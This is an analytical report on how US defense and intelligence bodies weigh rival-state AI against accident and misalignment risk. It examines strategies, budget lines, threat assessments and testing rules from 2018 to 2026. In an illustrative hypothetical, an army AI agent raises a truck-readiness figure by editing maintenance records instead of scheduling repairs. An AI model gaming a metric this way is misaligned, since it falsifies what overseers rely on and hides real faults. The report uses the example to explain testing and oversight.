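# How national security bureaucracies rank rival-state AI against accident and misalignment risk

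## What is being ranked, who ranks it, and what the public can see

Defense ministries and intelligence agencies face several dangers from artificial intelligence. A rival state may gain an advantage from the technology or attack with it, and an institution's own systems may break down or act against their users' wishes. Work on these dangers can compete for the same money, staff and time, so institutions rank them in practice, though few write the ranking down. The United States came close to doing so in January 2026. In an AI strategy addressed to senior Pentagon leaders, the Department of War (2026), a name the US Department of Defense has also used since September 2025, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

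Official documents rarely state that one risk is greater than another. This sentence does, but it is ambiguous. In AI research, alignment means agreement between what a system aims at and what its developers or operators intended. The strategy does not define the term, and elsewhere it uses "align" for ordinary agreement between policies. The secretary may have meant misbehaving AI models, poorly coordinated offices, or both. One sentence in a memorandum also doesn't settle what the department will buy, test or delay, because other officials make those decisions, some of them years earlier or later.

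### Three dangers that overlap

Rival-state AI risk is the danger that another state gains a military, intelligence or economic advantage from AI, or uses AI to attack. For example, a navy that could use AI to find hidden submarines would pose this risk to every country that relies on submarines for deterrence.

Accident risk is the danger that an AI system causes harm nobody intended, through error, misuse by its operators or unforeseen conditions. Suppose a warship's software sorts approaching boats into threats and bystanders, but its developers trained it only on clear-weather images. In fog, it labels a fishing boat as an attack craft, and the crew fires on it.

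Misalignment risk is the danger that an AI system pursues aims other than those its developers or operators intended. Suppose an army uses an AI agent, software that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, to raise the share of trucks ready for use. The agent finds that editing the maintenance records raises the figure faster than scheduling repairs, so it edits the records. Training the ship's software on more foggy images might fix it, but more trials of the truck agent would not help if the testers kept scoring it by the same readiness figure, because editing the records improves its score.

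These dangers overlap. An enemy can poison training data by planting false examples, so that the ship's software learns to ignore a certain shape of hull. Much of the checking that catches honest mistakes also helps defend against this kind of sabotage. A ministry that fears falling behind a rival may also deploy the software before anyone has tested it in fog. If the software fails in combat, it gives the rival the advantage that the ministry was trying to deny it. Even an official who cares only about the rival therefore has a reason to pay for testing. The disagreement is mostly about how much delay to accept for that testing.

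### From a national priority to a fielded system

No US office publishes a single list ranking rival-state AI against accident and misalignment risk, and the law on defense strategy does not require one. Under the US Code's *Secretary of Defense* section, as the text stood in 2024, the secretary must set out "the most critical and enduring threats" from "state or non-state actors" and explain how the department will prioritize among them. A rival's AI program fits that wording. An American AI system that malfunctions is not an actor, so a secretary could leave it out and still comply. The secretary must also explain how the department will handle the risks that result from its choices, and may discuss accidents there but does not have to.

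A ranking therefore has to come from a chain of decisions. The President issues a national security strategy. The secretary of defense turns it into a national defense strategy, normally every four years, with advice from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officer. Each year the secretary also issues Defense Planning Guidance, which gives the military services and defense agencies their priorities and spending limits.

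The next stage is the budget process, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) describes who leads each step. The under secretary of defense for policy leads the planning. Each service and agency then drafts a five-year spending plan, which the department's Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation reviews. The comptroller reviews the first year of the plans and turns it into a budget, which typically goes to the White House budget office in December and to Congress in February. The secretary can order changes after either review.

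This cycle typically begins more than two years before the year the department uses the money. Planning for fiscal year 2027, which started on October 1, 2026, would ordinarily have begun by the autumn of 2024, well before the January 2026 strategy. Late decisions can still reshape a request, but a budget that matches a strategy may have other origins, so the dates are worth checking before treating one as the cause of the other.

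The Department of War's memorandum of November 7, 2025, *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities*, changed part of this path. It began closing down the joint system for approving what the services need and left most of those decisions to the services. A council of senior officers must now rank "Key Operational Problems" every year. A new board, led jointly by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, takes up problems from the top of that list and recommends money for them from a special reserve. The rest of the budget process continues.

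The annual list is the department's closest thing to a formal ranking. It ranks military problems derived from the defense strategy and from concepts for fighting wars, so unreliable American AI would appear only if officials described it as one of those problems. Outsiders may not learn whether they did, because the memorandum provides for giving companies "a suitable version" of each problem but does not commit the department to publishing the ranking.

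Congress can then change any part of the request. The armed services committees write an authorization bill, which sets policy and recommends amounts, while the appropriations committees write the bill that provides the money. The committees sometimes disagree. The Congressional Research Service found that, for a selection of major weapons in the 2027 request, the House Armed Services Committee proposed $1.7 billion more in annual funding than the department had sought, while the House Appropriations Committee proposed $3.2 billion less. Neither bill had become law at the time of the analysis.

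Systems are tested after they are funded. Congress has written some testing requirements into law, and the department adds others. A board created under the January 2026 strategy may waive the department's own requirements. An acquisition official then decides whether a program goes into production, and service leaders and commanders decide when units start using the system. A danger that ranked low in every earlier document can still stop a system at this point if a test reveals it and someone has the power to act on the result.

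### What testing can establish

Test and evaluation (T&E) means trying a system out and judging the results. Developmental testing checks the design. For the ship's software, engineers would measure how often it mislabels boats in different light and weather, and check what happens when a camera fails. Operational testing checks use in realistic conditions. An ordinary crew would run the software at sea, at night, with radio jamming and a tired officer on watch. Some faults appear only in these conditions, such as accurate software giving its warnings too late for the crew to question them.

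Each service has organizations that run operational tests. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to oversee this testing independently of the people who develop and buy the weapons. DOT&E also oversees live-fire testing, which examines how well weapons destroy their targets and how well American equipment and crews survive being hit.

Assurance is the evidence and argument that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. It draws on test results, records of the training data, analysis of the design, and limits on use, such as an order to switch the ship's software off in fog. With AI, this evidence can become outdated quickly because developers may replace a model within months. Results from the old version support the new one only if somebody shows that the relevant behavior has stayed the same.

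In failure analysis, investigators work out why something went wrong and pass the lesson on to later designers and users. With the truck agent, they would learn that the readiness figure was a bad target. No test scored by that figure could have exposed this fault.

### How to read a budget line

Most of the money for new military technology is in a budget title called research, development, test and evaluation, or RDT&E. The name doesn't show how much of the money goes to testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on RDT&E divides it into eight kinds of work, from basic research to software pilot programs, and the largest share in fiscal year 2025, 37 percent, went to upgrading systems already in the field or cleared for full production.

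Each program has a numbered line. In the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the yearly table of these lines, DOT&E's main entry has the number 0605118OTE. The closing letters identify the office, a separate "06" marks the money as management support, and a "U" marks the line as unclassified. The table gives amounts in thousands of dollars, so the figure 136,226 under 2025 means $136.2 million. The columns mix money of quite different standing:

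| Column in the April 2026 table | What it records |
|---|---|
| FY 2025 actuals | Funding that the department recorded for a completed year |
| FY 2026 discretionary enacted | Money that Congress provided through annual appropriations |
| FY 2026 PL 119-21 spend plan | Money that the department plans to use from the 2025 reconciliation law, a separate budget law |
| FY 2027 discretionary request | Money that the President wants from annual appropriations |
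| FY 2027 mandatory request | Money that depends on Congress passing another reconciliation law |

A request is a proposal, while an enacted sum allows agencies to sign contracts and pay salaries, though the cash may leave the Treasury years later. Every column in the table reports "total obligational authority," roughly the funding available for such commitments, so even the "actuals" do not show cash paid out.

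The amount Congress enacts can also differ from the final amount. The Congressional Research Service put the main research title for 2025 at $141.2 billion, and the department later recorded $143.3 billion for the same title that year. Officials can shift some money between lines after Congress has acted. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* of November 2025 aims to let program leaders shift more of it without congressional approval. Reconciliation money is even harder to follow, because Congress passed the 2025 law without the usual explanatory statement tying each provision to budget lines, and the department has until September 30, 2029, to use the funds.

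Readers cannot get a total for testing from the table. Besides DOT&E's account, it has separate lines for developmental testing, test ranges and missile defense trials, and live-fire testing appears under both DOT&E and the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Many programs also pay for developmental tests out of their own development lines, which don't show the cost of testing separately. When one testing line shrinks, the work may have ended or moved to another line.

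### The crowding-out claim in three forms

Crowding out means that one priority reduces the money, staff, authority or attention that another would otherwise have received. In military AI, the claim is that competition with a rival reduces these resources for testing, assurance and failure analysis. The claim takes three forms, and one can be true while another is false.

In the simplest case, testing receives less money than it otherwise would have, or its budget grows more slowly than the number and difficulty of the systems that need testing. Budget lines can provide some evidence of this, subject to the cautions above.

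Another form involves staffing. Regardless of its budget, an institution may employ fewer testers, or testers who depend more on the program they are judging. Staffing records and lines of reporting provide evidence of this. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reports that in May 2025 the secretary ordered DOT&E to drop functions that the law did not require and to cut its civilian staff.

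The last form is authority, the power to examine a program, insist on a test or hold up fielding. Funding does not guarantee it. In fiscal 2024 DOT&E received $10.6 million specifically to widen its oversight of programs on a fast acquisition pathway, yet by February 2026 its oversight list covered 15 of about 110 such programs (Military Times, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, 2026). Losing staff can also reduce authority. A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) quotes GAO's finding that the staff cuts removed senior civilians who had put DOT&E "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programs, and that this affected how relevant the services considered the office.

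DOT&E oversees weapons of every kind, so changes there are only indirect evidence about AI. The word "otherwise" in the definition poses a harder problem. A smaller office is consistent with the claim, but a general drive to cut the civilian workforce could shrink it just as much, even without any concern about a rival.

### What classification hides

The department requested $343.7 billion for RDT&E in 2027, of which $58.7 billion, about 17 percent, appears only as lump sums for classified programs. Some unclassified lines reveal little more, such as the Missile Defense Agency's "Regarding Trench" and a line elsewhere in the table titled "WALKOFF." Intelligence agencies have their own budget process, and the government publishes little about their budgets beyond the totals.

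Guidance is as hard for the public to see as spending. The law requires the defense secretary to give Congress the national defense strategy in classified and unclassified forms. The January 2026 strategy has a classified annex, and the secretary also wanted to speed up the initiatives in it. Defense Planning Guidance, where officials first weigh priorities against spending limits, is an internal document, though the congressional defense committees receive a briefing on it.

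Hidden spending could change the ranking in either direction. It may fund careful work on the failures of AI systems, which officials would have good reason to keep from an enemy, or it may fund weapons that moved ahead with less testing than the public ones. Visible spending therefore can't be used to estimate the rest. Secrecy can also hinder official testers. GAO found that DOT&E had lost some of its secure workspace, which made it harder for the staff who follow individual programs to oversee the classified ones.

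## Reading the ranking in strategies and threat assessments

Public strategies are the easiest part of this record to find and to misread, because officials write them for Congress, allies, rivals and companies that might sell to the department, as well as for the staff who must carry them out. A page about responsible AI may commit nobody to anything, while one sentence giving an office 90 days to write a rule may change what the military buys. To find the ranking, a reader has to check whether a strategy makes the same kinds of commitments on rival-state AI, accidents and misalignment.

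### Five questions to ask about each danger

A reader can take rival-state AI risk, accident risk and misalignment risk in turn and answer five questions about each.

1. Does the document name the danger? The exact wording matters, because a phrase such as "AI risk" could mean any of the three.
2. Does it treat the danger as a threat or as a constraint? A threat is something the institution must act against, and a constraint is a condition on other work. If a navy orders its staff to field AI faster than the enemy, with appropriate safeguards, the enemy is the threat and accidents are a constraint.
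3. Does a particular office or official own the work? "Agencies" and "the Department" don't count, since nobody in particular answers for a failure.
4. Is there a deadline? A date or a number of days counts. "On an ongoing basis" does not.
5. Does money come with it? An amount is good evidence and a named fund is weaker evidence. A task that is "subject to the availability of appropriations" has no money yet.

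A threat tends to get its own program, with a leader and a budget, while a constraint is handled within another program, whose leader has a reason to spend as little on it as possible. Some documents go further and list the safeguard itself as an obstacle, which deserves a separate entry.

Giving a named official a deadline and a budget to address a risk is better evidence of priority than any adjective used to describe it. For example, the army's truck agent raised the readiness figure by editing maintenance records. If the army orders only that such agents must stay under human control, it has acknowledged misalignment risk but committed nothing to reducing it. It shows higher priority if it also gives its chief tester 120 days and a budget to compare the agent's records with the trucks themselves.

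Readers should distinguish "unknown" from "no," especially when only a summary or a reviewer's account of a document is public. They should also check whether a document is still in force, since a new president can cancel a predecessor's memorandum.

### Why counting words misleads

Counting how often a document mentions each danger can mislead, although it looks quicker and more objective. In the six-page January 2026 AI strategy, "race" appears five times, which fits the document's emphasis on competition. But "China" and "Russia" never appear, so a count of rival states would give zero for one of the department's most competitive statements on AI. "Robust" appears four times, but never as a requirement for a military system. Two uses describe competition between small teams, one describes experimentation, and one praises commercial models for becoming "smarter and more robust every day."

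A single word can also cover several dangers. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which President Biden issued in October 2024, defined "AI safety" to include malicious use as well as accidents and unintended behavior. Counting uses of "safety" in that text would therefore lump an enemy's use of AI together with the failure of an American system.

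The amount of text a strategy gives a subject is an equally poor guide to resources. *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, compares how much text three successive defense strategies gave to each subject. Homeland defense gained the most prominence in 2026, yet the homeland missions used less than 1 percent of a force of about two million active, reserve and National Guard troops. In 2022 the Defense Department called climate change "potentially catastrophic" and then requested a relatively modest $3 billion to $5 billion a year for it. Some of the text also has little to do with threats. The 2026 strategy refers to the president 47 times, which CSIS takes as a sign of reluctance to get ahead of him.

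The public text is also short because the department publishes only a summary of a longer classified document. The newer strategies average 18 pages, compared with 86 for defense reviews under the system that ended before 2018. According to CSIS, Congress wanted a classified strategy because the public ones had failed to state trade-offs clearly. The public summary is therefore most likely to omit the choices that would settle a ranking. Counts can still show whether a subject was added or dropped between editions of the same document, which is how CSIS mostly uses them.

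### Seven strategies from 2018 to 2026

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) compared nine early Pentagon AI strategies and plans, including the department's 2018 AI strategy, with the features of a comprehensive strategy. The nine documents did not fully describe the risks of adopting AI, or the resources and investments that the work would need. In its strategies, the department did warn that failing to adopt AI could leave American forces less able to defend the country. Without a full account of resources, outsiders could not tell how much the department meant to spend on addressing the risks of adopting AI or of failing to adopt it.

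The department agreed with the criticism. In November 2023 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) replaced the 2018 document with a Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy. GAO closed its recommendation because the new strategy included four principles from GAO's own accountability framework: data, governance, performance and monitoring. In the terms of the five questions, these principles are real constraints on adoption, since an office that monitors a system's performance has some chance of noticing that it fails in fog. But GAO assessed whether the guidance existed, and its decision does not show that every program followed it.

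In the same review, GAO told the department to define which organizations were responsible for what in AI, and this took longer. CDAO received a charter in November 2024, but in August 2025 the department moved the office under the under secretary for research and engineering and ordered the charter rewritten. By August 2026, officials expected to finish the charter and a related directive in April 2027, five years after the recommendation. This affects how to read every Pentagon AI strategy issued in between, because when a strategy assigned a task to "components", the department had not settled which of them would do what.

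The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* still cites the 2023 strategy as a source of authority, alongside the January 2026 strategy. Air Force staff therefore work under both the older text's monitoring principles and the newer one's emphasis on speed.

The National Defense Strategies cover the whole department, and AI is a small part of them. In 2022 the department called China its "most consequential strategic competitor" and Russia an "acute threat." The public text of that edition contained no numbers except dates. The 2026 edition, released on January 23, puts defense of the homeland first, followed by deterring China, sharing burdens with allies and reviving the defense industry. Its account of the security environment has headings for the homeland and hemisphere, China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to McBrien (2026) in *Trump Administration Releases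 2026 National Defense Strategy*. An American AI system that malfunctions has no obvious place under any of these headings. According to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Department of War publishes National Defense Strategy 2026*, AI is among the new technologies the department wants to adopt as it rebuilds the industrial base.

Even among foreign threats, the 2026 ranking may not amount to a choice. A briefing by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) cites an expert at the Stimson Center, another Washington research institute, who criticizes the strategy for ranking threats by importance while implying that the country can deal with the higher and lower ones at once. A ranking reflects a choice only when the institution gives up a lower priority for a higher one. The same test applies to claims that speed and safety go together.

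Biden's October 2024 memorandum covered AI failure in more detail than the other six documents. It warned that without "responsible speed" the country risked losing ground to strategic competitors, and it gave intelligence officials 180 days to identify where foreign actors could disrupt the AI supply chain. But it also listed nine risks from the government's own use of AI, including danger to life and property, operators who misunderstand a system's limits, excessive trust in its outputs, and poor performance outside its training conditions. Only the last risk centered on foreign states, which might manipulate American systems.

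The White House assigned duties for managing these risks. Each agency using AI in national security systems had to have a chief AI officer and a governance board, and to inventory its high-impact uses every year. High-impact systems needed sufficient testing, trained operators and continued monitoring, although agencies could waive these requirements. Department heads had 180 days to issue guidance. For misalignment risk, the memorandum gave the AI Safety Institute, a civilian office in the Commerce Department, 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two advanced models before release. Part of the testing was to check whether a model could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior."

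Many of the testing tasks with deadlines concerned what a model could help a hostile person do, such as attack computer networks or build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. But the order to prioritize research on robustness and reliability had no deadline or funding amount. President Biden's staff argued that safe AI would help the country keep its lead, and did not rank the dangers against each other.

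President Trump rescinded that memorandum and its associated guidance on June 5, 2026, through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The rescinded memorandum is still evidence of what an earlier administration ordered, but it no longer imposes any duties.

The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), which came out between the two memorandums, promises to "evaluate, sort, and prioritize." It includes AI on a short list of core national interests, with the aim that American technology and standards "drive the world forward." Its chapter on Asia names AI as one of the fields that will decide future military power and says the country must invest in research to keep its advantage. Both passages treat AI as something to lead in, and neither mentions that an American system might fail.

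The table applies the five questions to the seven strategies and the June 2026 memorandum. Its entries for the 2018 and 2023 AI strategies are based on GAO's review, and those for the two defense strategies are based on the published analyses above. "Unknown" means that these accounts are not enough to answer the question.

| Document and status | Rival-state AI risk | Accident risk | Misalignment risk | Money |
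|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 Defense AI Strategy, replaced in 2023 | Implied by the warning against failing to adopt AI | No full account of adoption risks | Unknown | No full account of resources |
| 2022 National Defense Strategy, replaced in 2026 | China is the main competitor; place of AI unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No figures in the public text |
| 2023 AI Adoption Strategy, still cited | Unknown | Constraint, through performance and monitoring principles | Unknown | Unknown |
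| October 2024 memorandum, rescinded June 2026 | Threat, with owners and deadlines | Named in detail, with owners and a 180-day deadline for guidance | Named as "unintended behavior," with a 180-day testing task | No amounts |
| 2025 National Security Strategy, in force | AI leadership is a core interest | Absent from the core interests and the passage on military technology | Absent from the same passages | Calls for research investment without an amount |
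| 2026 National Defense Strategy, in force | China is the second priority; AI is a technology to adopt | Unknown | Unknown | No budget levels |
| January 2026 AI strategy, in force | Threat from unnamed adversaries, with owners and deadlines | No owner or deadline; testing appears among the "blockers" | Possibly ranked below the risk of delay; no owner or deadline | Named funds without amounts |
| June 2026 memorandum, in force | Threat, with owners and deadlines | Requirement, with owners and 120-day deadlines | Partly covered by "steerable" and "controllable" | Mostly dependent on future appropriations |

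Too much is unknown to conclude that every administration since 2018 has put rivals first and neglected AI failures. The firmest comparison is between the three documents that give detailed orders about AI. In October 2024 and June 2026, presidents gave named officials tasks with deadlines to address both the danger of falling behind rivals and the danger of AI failures. In January 2026, the defense secretary set such tasks only for the danger of falling behind.

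### What the January 2026 strategy rewards

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's sentence on "imperfect alignment" is ambiguous, but the paragraph around it is clearer. Under the heading "Speed Wins," he tells staff to treat adoption rates and cycle time, the time from an idea or a fault to a working update, as "decisive variables." After the disputed sentence, he orders CDAO to measure how fast projects deploy. Under either meaning of "alignment," he is telling officials to accept more imperfection in return for less delay.

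Hegseth gives competition as the reason. He begins by calling the military's adoption of AI a race, predicts that it will remain one "for the foreseeable future," and later writes of an "AI arms race." He starts from the view that the United States is ahead and must build on its lead. On this view, delay is harmful because every month allows an adversary to catch up. The strategy gives no comparable account of the harm a faulty system would do.

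The Department of War chose seven "Pace-Setting Projects" to put this into practice, three of which concern fighting. Swarm Forge pairs elite combat units with technology developers to find and test ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network builds AI agents for managing battles, from planning campaigns to carrying out the steps that lead to a strike. Ender's Foundry improves simulations so that American forces stay ahead of adversaries that use AI.

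Two of the projects are for intelligence. Open Arsenal is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years," and Project Grant is meant to replace fixed deterrence with changing pressure on an opponent. The remaining two serve the whole department. GenAI.mil gives three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models, and Enterprise Agents produces a method for quickly and securely building AI agents for office work.

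None of the seven projects has assurance or failure analysis as its stated purpose, but some could still produce evidence about failures. A good simulation can test software on thousands of foggy night voyages that would be too dangerous for a real crew, and an elite unit trying out a drone swarm will soon learn when the drones lose contact. Whether that evidence reaches anyone outside the project depends on what its leader has to report.

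Each of the seven leading projects has a single accountable leader, who shows progress every month to the deputy secretary and the under secretary for research and engineering. The users due to take over each project had six months, until July 9, 2026, to give a first demonstration. Every service, combatant command and defense agency had 30 days to name at least three more projects to follow the leading seven, and CDAO ranks that larger group "by speed and impact."

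Several other measures also encourage faster or wider use of AI. CDAO must track how quickly projects deploy and how long their operating cycles take, and arrange for new commercial models to reach users within 30 days of public release. An office that refuses CDAO's request for data has seven days to justify the refusal. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their funding. The department will rely "principally" on how much people use a system and how it affects their missions when deciding which AI efforts to keep funding.

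No measure in the public text covers errors, accidents, near misses or performance in unfamiliar conditions. "Mission impact" comes closest. If the officers assessing the warship's software recorded every fishing boat it labeled an attack craft, frequent mislabeling would lower its mission impact score. Usage would not reveal these errors, because a tired crew can rely all night on software that is often wrong. Both measures could mislead in the case of the truck agent. Staff would use it every day and the readiness figure would rise, so it would look like a success and keep its funding.

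The strategy does set one standard for the quality of a model's answers. It directs CDAO to create benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days and buyers to treat them as a primary criterion. The stated concern is ideological "tuning" that stops a model from giving truthful responses. Such a benchmark might catch some false answers from a chatbot, but it would not help check whether a ship's software can recognize a hull in fog.

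In a passage titled "Wartime Approach to Blockers," Hegseth lists test and evaluation and certification, along with contracting, hiring, data sharing and security approvals, among the areas where officials must remove blockers to "rapid experimentation and fielding." Some blockers in testing are surely real. A program may wait months for a range or repeat a trial that another service has already run, and removing that delay would not reduce safety. But the passage does not distinguish such delays from the time needed to produce evidence, and Hegseth tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war."

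### If the safety duties are somewhere else

A defender of the strategy could reply that this reads too much into one memorandum, which is meant to get a slow organization moving, not to set out testing procedures. Officials presented it that way. GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, as saying that "speed defines victory in the AI era." The duties that keep systems safe could be in directives, contracts and statutes that the secretary saw no need to repeat.

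This reply has good support. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from the National Defense University's Institute for National Strategic Studies, notes that both armed services committees included AI governance and model assessment in their versions of the fiscal year 2026 defense authorization bill. Committee texts can change before they become law, but these show that legislators were dealing with oversight elsewhere while the department was writing about speed.

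The June 2026 memorandum provides stronger support. It makes "assurance" one of four policy pillars and requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines a robust system as one that keeps working outside its intended conditions, which covers the ship in fog. Steerability means being able to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives, which comes close to what AI researchers mean by alignment. Controllability means being able to monitor and correct a system.

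The White House also made the defense secretary, working through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the director of national intelligence responsible for submitting standard methods for testing AI within 120 days. The same three officials had 120 days to write a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance. Agencies had 120 days to change their buying rules so that they could bring in the most advanced models quickly. The formal deadline for all three tasks was October 3, 2026.

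The memorandum's testing and assurance work may differ from its buying rules in funding. The memorandum calls for an AI test range and the development of better assurance methods, but makes both subject to the availability of appropriations. The buying rules need little more than staff time, so agencies could meet the deadline for them with the money they had. The memorandum also defines "AI incident response" to include detecting and analyzing technical malfunctions, but it never uses the term again, so it assigns that job to no official.

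Reviewers disagree about whether the June memorandum favors adoption or caution. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from putting cautious governance first to putting adoption first. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the memorandum alongside a June executive order on AI security and sees an administration that has become more careful since taking office. These descriptions can both be accurate because they use different baselines. The memorandum treats adoption as more urgent than Biden's did, but it sets out assurance far more concretely than Hegseth's January strategy.

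In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, two former officials consider how the memo might work in practice. Vinh Nguyen, once the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, reads it as requiring both speed and safeguards. Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon under Biden, finds more continuity than change from the 2024 memorandum. He doubts whether this administration will carry out the language on accountability, and one can't tell from the text whether it will.

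Nguyen also draws attention to a danger outside the three, that a supplier could switch off, degrade or secretly alter an AI system that troops depend on. Much of the assurance pillar is about requiring agencies to prevent this. The background is a dispute in which the AI company Anthropic refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. Work on this problem can appear under "assurance" in a plan or budget without making any system more reliable, so the label alone isn't evidence of attention to accidents or misalignment.

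The reply is partly right, because the January strategy does not show that the US government gave nobody responsibility for AI failures in 2026. But the strategy can still change lower-level rules. It orders CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with its directives, and its waiver board can set aside the department's own rules. A safety duty in a lower-level rule is secure only if it survives both the revision and any waivers. The earlier audit also gives reason to doubt that lower-level documents always supplied the details, because GAO examined the associated plans as well as the main strategy and found gaps across all nine.

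### What a threat assessment can rank

Intelligence agencies rank dangers in threat assessments. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026), a group of 18 agencies, published its Annual Threat Assessment in March 2026 in response to a provision of the intelligence authorization act for fiscal year 2021. The introduction describes it as a report of "worldwide threats" to national security that focuses mainly on the most direct and serious ones over the next year.

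That assignment favors rival-state AI risk before any analyst makes a judgment. The agencies collect information on foreign governments, terrorist groups and traffickers. They can watch a Chinese laboratory hire engineers and buy chips, but a fault in an American warship's software is a matter for the Navy and its testers. The one-year horizon also favors dangers that are already developing over those that would follow from more capable systems later. If an assessment left out American AI failures, that would not show that the agencies considered them unlikely.

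The 2026 assessment does address accident and misalignment risk. It says it is "essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines." It also says that military and intelligence uses of AI carry risks, and that engineers must reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before those uses spread widely. But it covers China much more fully. It calls China the most capable competitor in AI, reports China's aim of displacing the United States as the leader by 2030, and lists the skilled people, large datasets, government funding and foreign partnerships China is using to pursue that aim.

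Only the first two of the five questions work well here, because intelligence analysts do not assign tasks or money for any danger. It is more useful to check whether they say who might cause harm, how and when. They do so for China, but they only warn about loss of human control, without giving an example, a likelihood or a date.

The director of national intelligence told the House intelligence committee on March 19 that humans must stay in control of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people" (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*). This is closer to misalignment risk than anything in the written assessment, because the machine itself is a possible source of the threat. Gabbard said the briefing represented the agencies' assessments and not personal opinion. But the claim about China includes the phrase "the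 IC assesses," which marks an analytic judgment, and the warning about machines does not. The warning is therefore good evidence that senior officials recognized the danger, but only weak evidence that analysts had studied it.

The order of topics in the threat assessment is a poor guide to the relative size of the dangers. Drug trafficking, migration and terrorism come first, and AI comes after the Arctic. Gabbard explained that the assessment follows the priorities in the president's National Security Strategy, starting with the homeland. CSIS found the 2026 National Defense Strategy similarly close to the president's document. When all three documents put the homeland first, that reflects a single decision rather than agreement among independent institutions.

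The assessment supports both sides on the pace of fielding. The agencies report that each army in Ukraine has been devising new measures and countermeasures against drones and autonomous weapons within weeks. A force that needed a year to approve each software update would lose that contest, which is the best argument for Hegseth's impatience. But the agencies also want engineers to deal with the risks of autonomy "before they are broadly deployed." The January strategy, written two months earlier, measures its projects by how soon they are deployed and includes no such condition.

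## Checking what testing rules require and who can waive them

The testing rules, and who can waive them, determine whether anyone has to deal with those risks before a system is widely deployed. A strict rule that one official can waive may protect troops less than a weaker rule that only Congress can change.

### Four kinds of rule

A statute binds the Defense Department until Congress amends it, unless the statute lets an official make exceptions. A directive is an order from the department's own leaders, who can rewrite or waive it. Guidance describes good practice, and program managers can depart from it more freely. A contract term binds the department and a supplier for as long as both accept it.

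For any rule, a reader should find out who has to test what, which decision must wait for the result, and who can grant an exception. The decision is easy to overlook, but if nothing has to wait for the result, testers may find a serious fault only after troops are already using the system.

| Rule | What is tested, and by whom | Decision that must wait | Who can make an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
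| Statute on operational testing | Major weapons in realistic combat conditions; DOT&E approves the plan | Production beyond the first small batches | Congress, by changing the law |
| Statute on AI assessment, passed for fiscal year 2026 | AI systems with at least 500 users a year; a team led by CDAO sets the method | None; assessments are due by January 1, 2028 | Congress, by changing the law |
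| Directive 3000.09, testing duties | All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons; the service or agency that owns them | Fielding | No one under the directive's waiver clause; possibly the Barrier Removal Board |
| Directive 3000.09, senior review | Some autonomous weapons; three senior officials check the evidence | Formal development, then fielding | The deputy secretary, for urgent military need; possibly the board |
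| Guidance on AI | Depends on the system and its use | Often none | Program leaders or the board |
| Contract term | Whatever the department and supplier agree | Often delivery or a particular use | The two parties together |

### Operational testing under federal law

Title 10 of the US Code has long barred a major weapon program from going beyond low-rate initial production, the first small batches, until it completes initial operational testing. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, approves the test plan in advance and later reports whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The test must take place in the field with typical military users, so a simulation alone can't satisfy the law.

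This rule is hard to set aside, but it covers only some purchases. It protects the warship's crew if their software belongs to a major program heading for full production, but it does not cover a commercial language model the department subscribes to, because the subscription is not a major weapon program and has no production stage to delay.

Carrying out a statutory duty also takes staff, and GAO warned that continued staff limits would make it hard for DOT&E to oversee testing effectively. Congress has protected one group of testers. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a section that requires the secretary to give Congress a certification before eliminating certain cyber red teams, which attack American systems to find their weaknesses.

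### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's main rule on AI in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter issued in November 2012. A 2017 change to *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) only updated titles and references. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the version that took effect in January 2023, is a fuller rewrite.

Neither the directive nor any other US policy bans autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has chosen.

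The testing duties cover both kinds, however the department bought the weapon and whether or not DOT&E oversees it. The service or agency that owns the weapon must run developmental and operational tests in realistic conditions, against an enemy that adapts. The tests must include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior," which is the closest the directive comes to addressing misalignment risk. Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the AI with new data. When the software changes after initial operational testing, DOT&E can order more tests to check that the new version has not weakened a critical safety feature.

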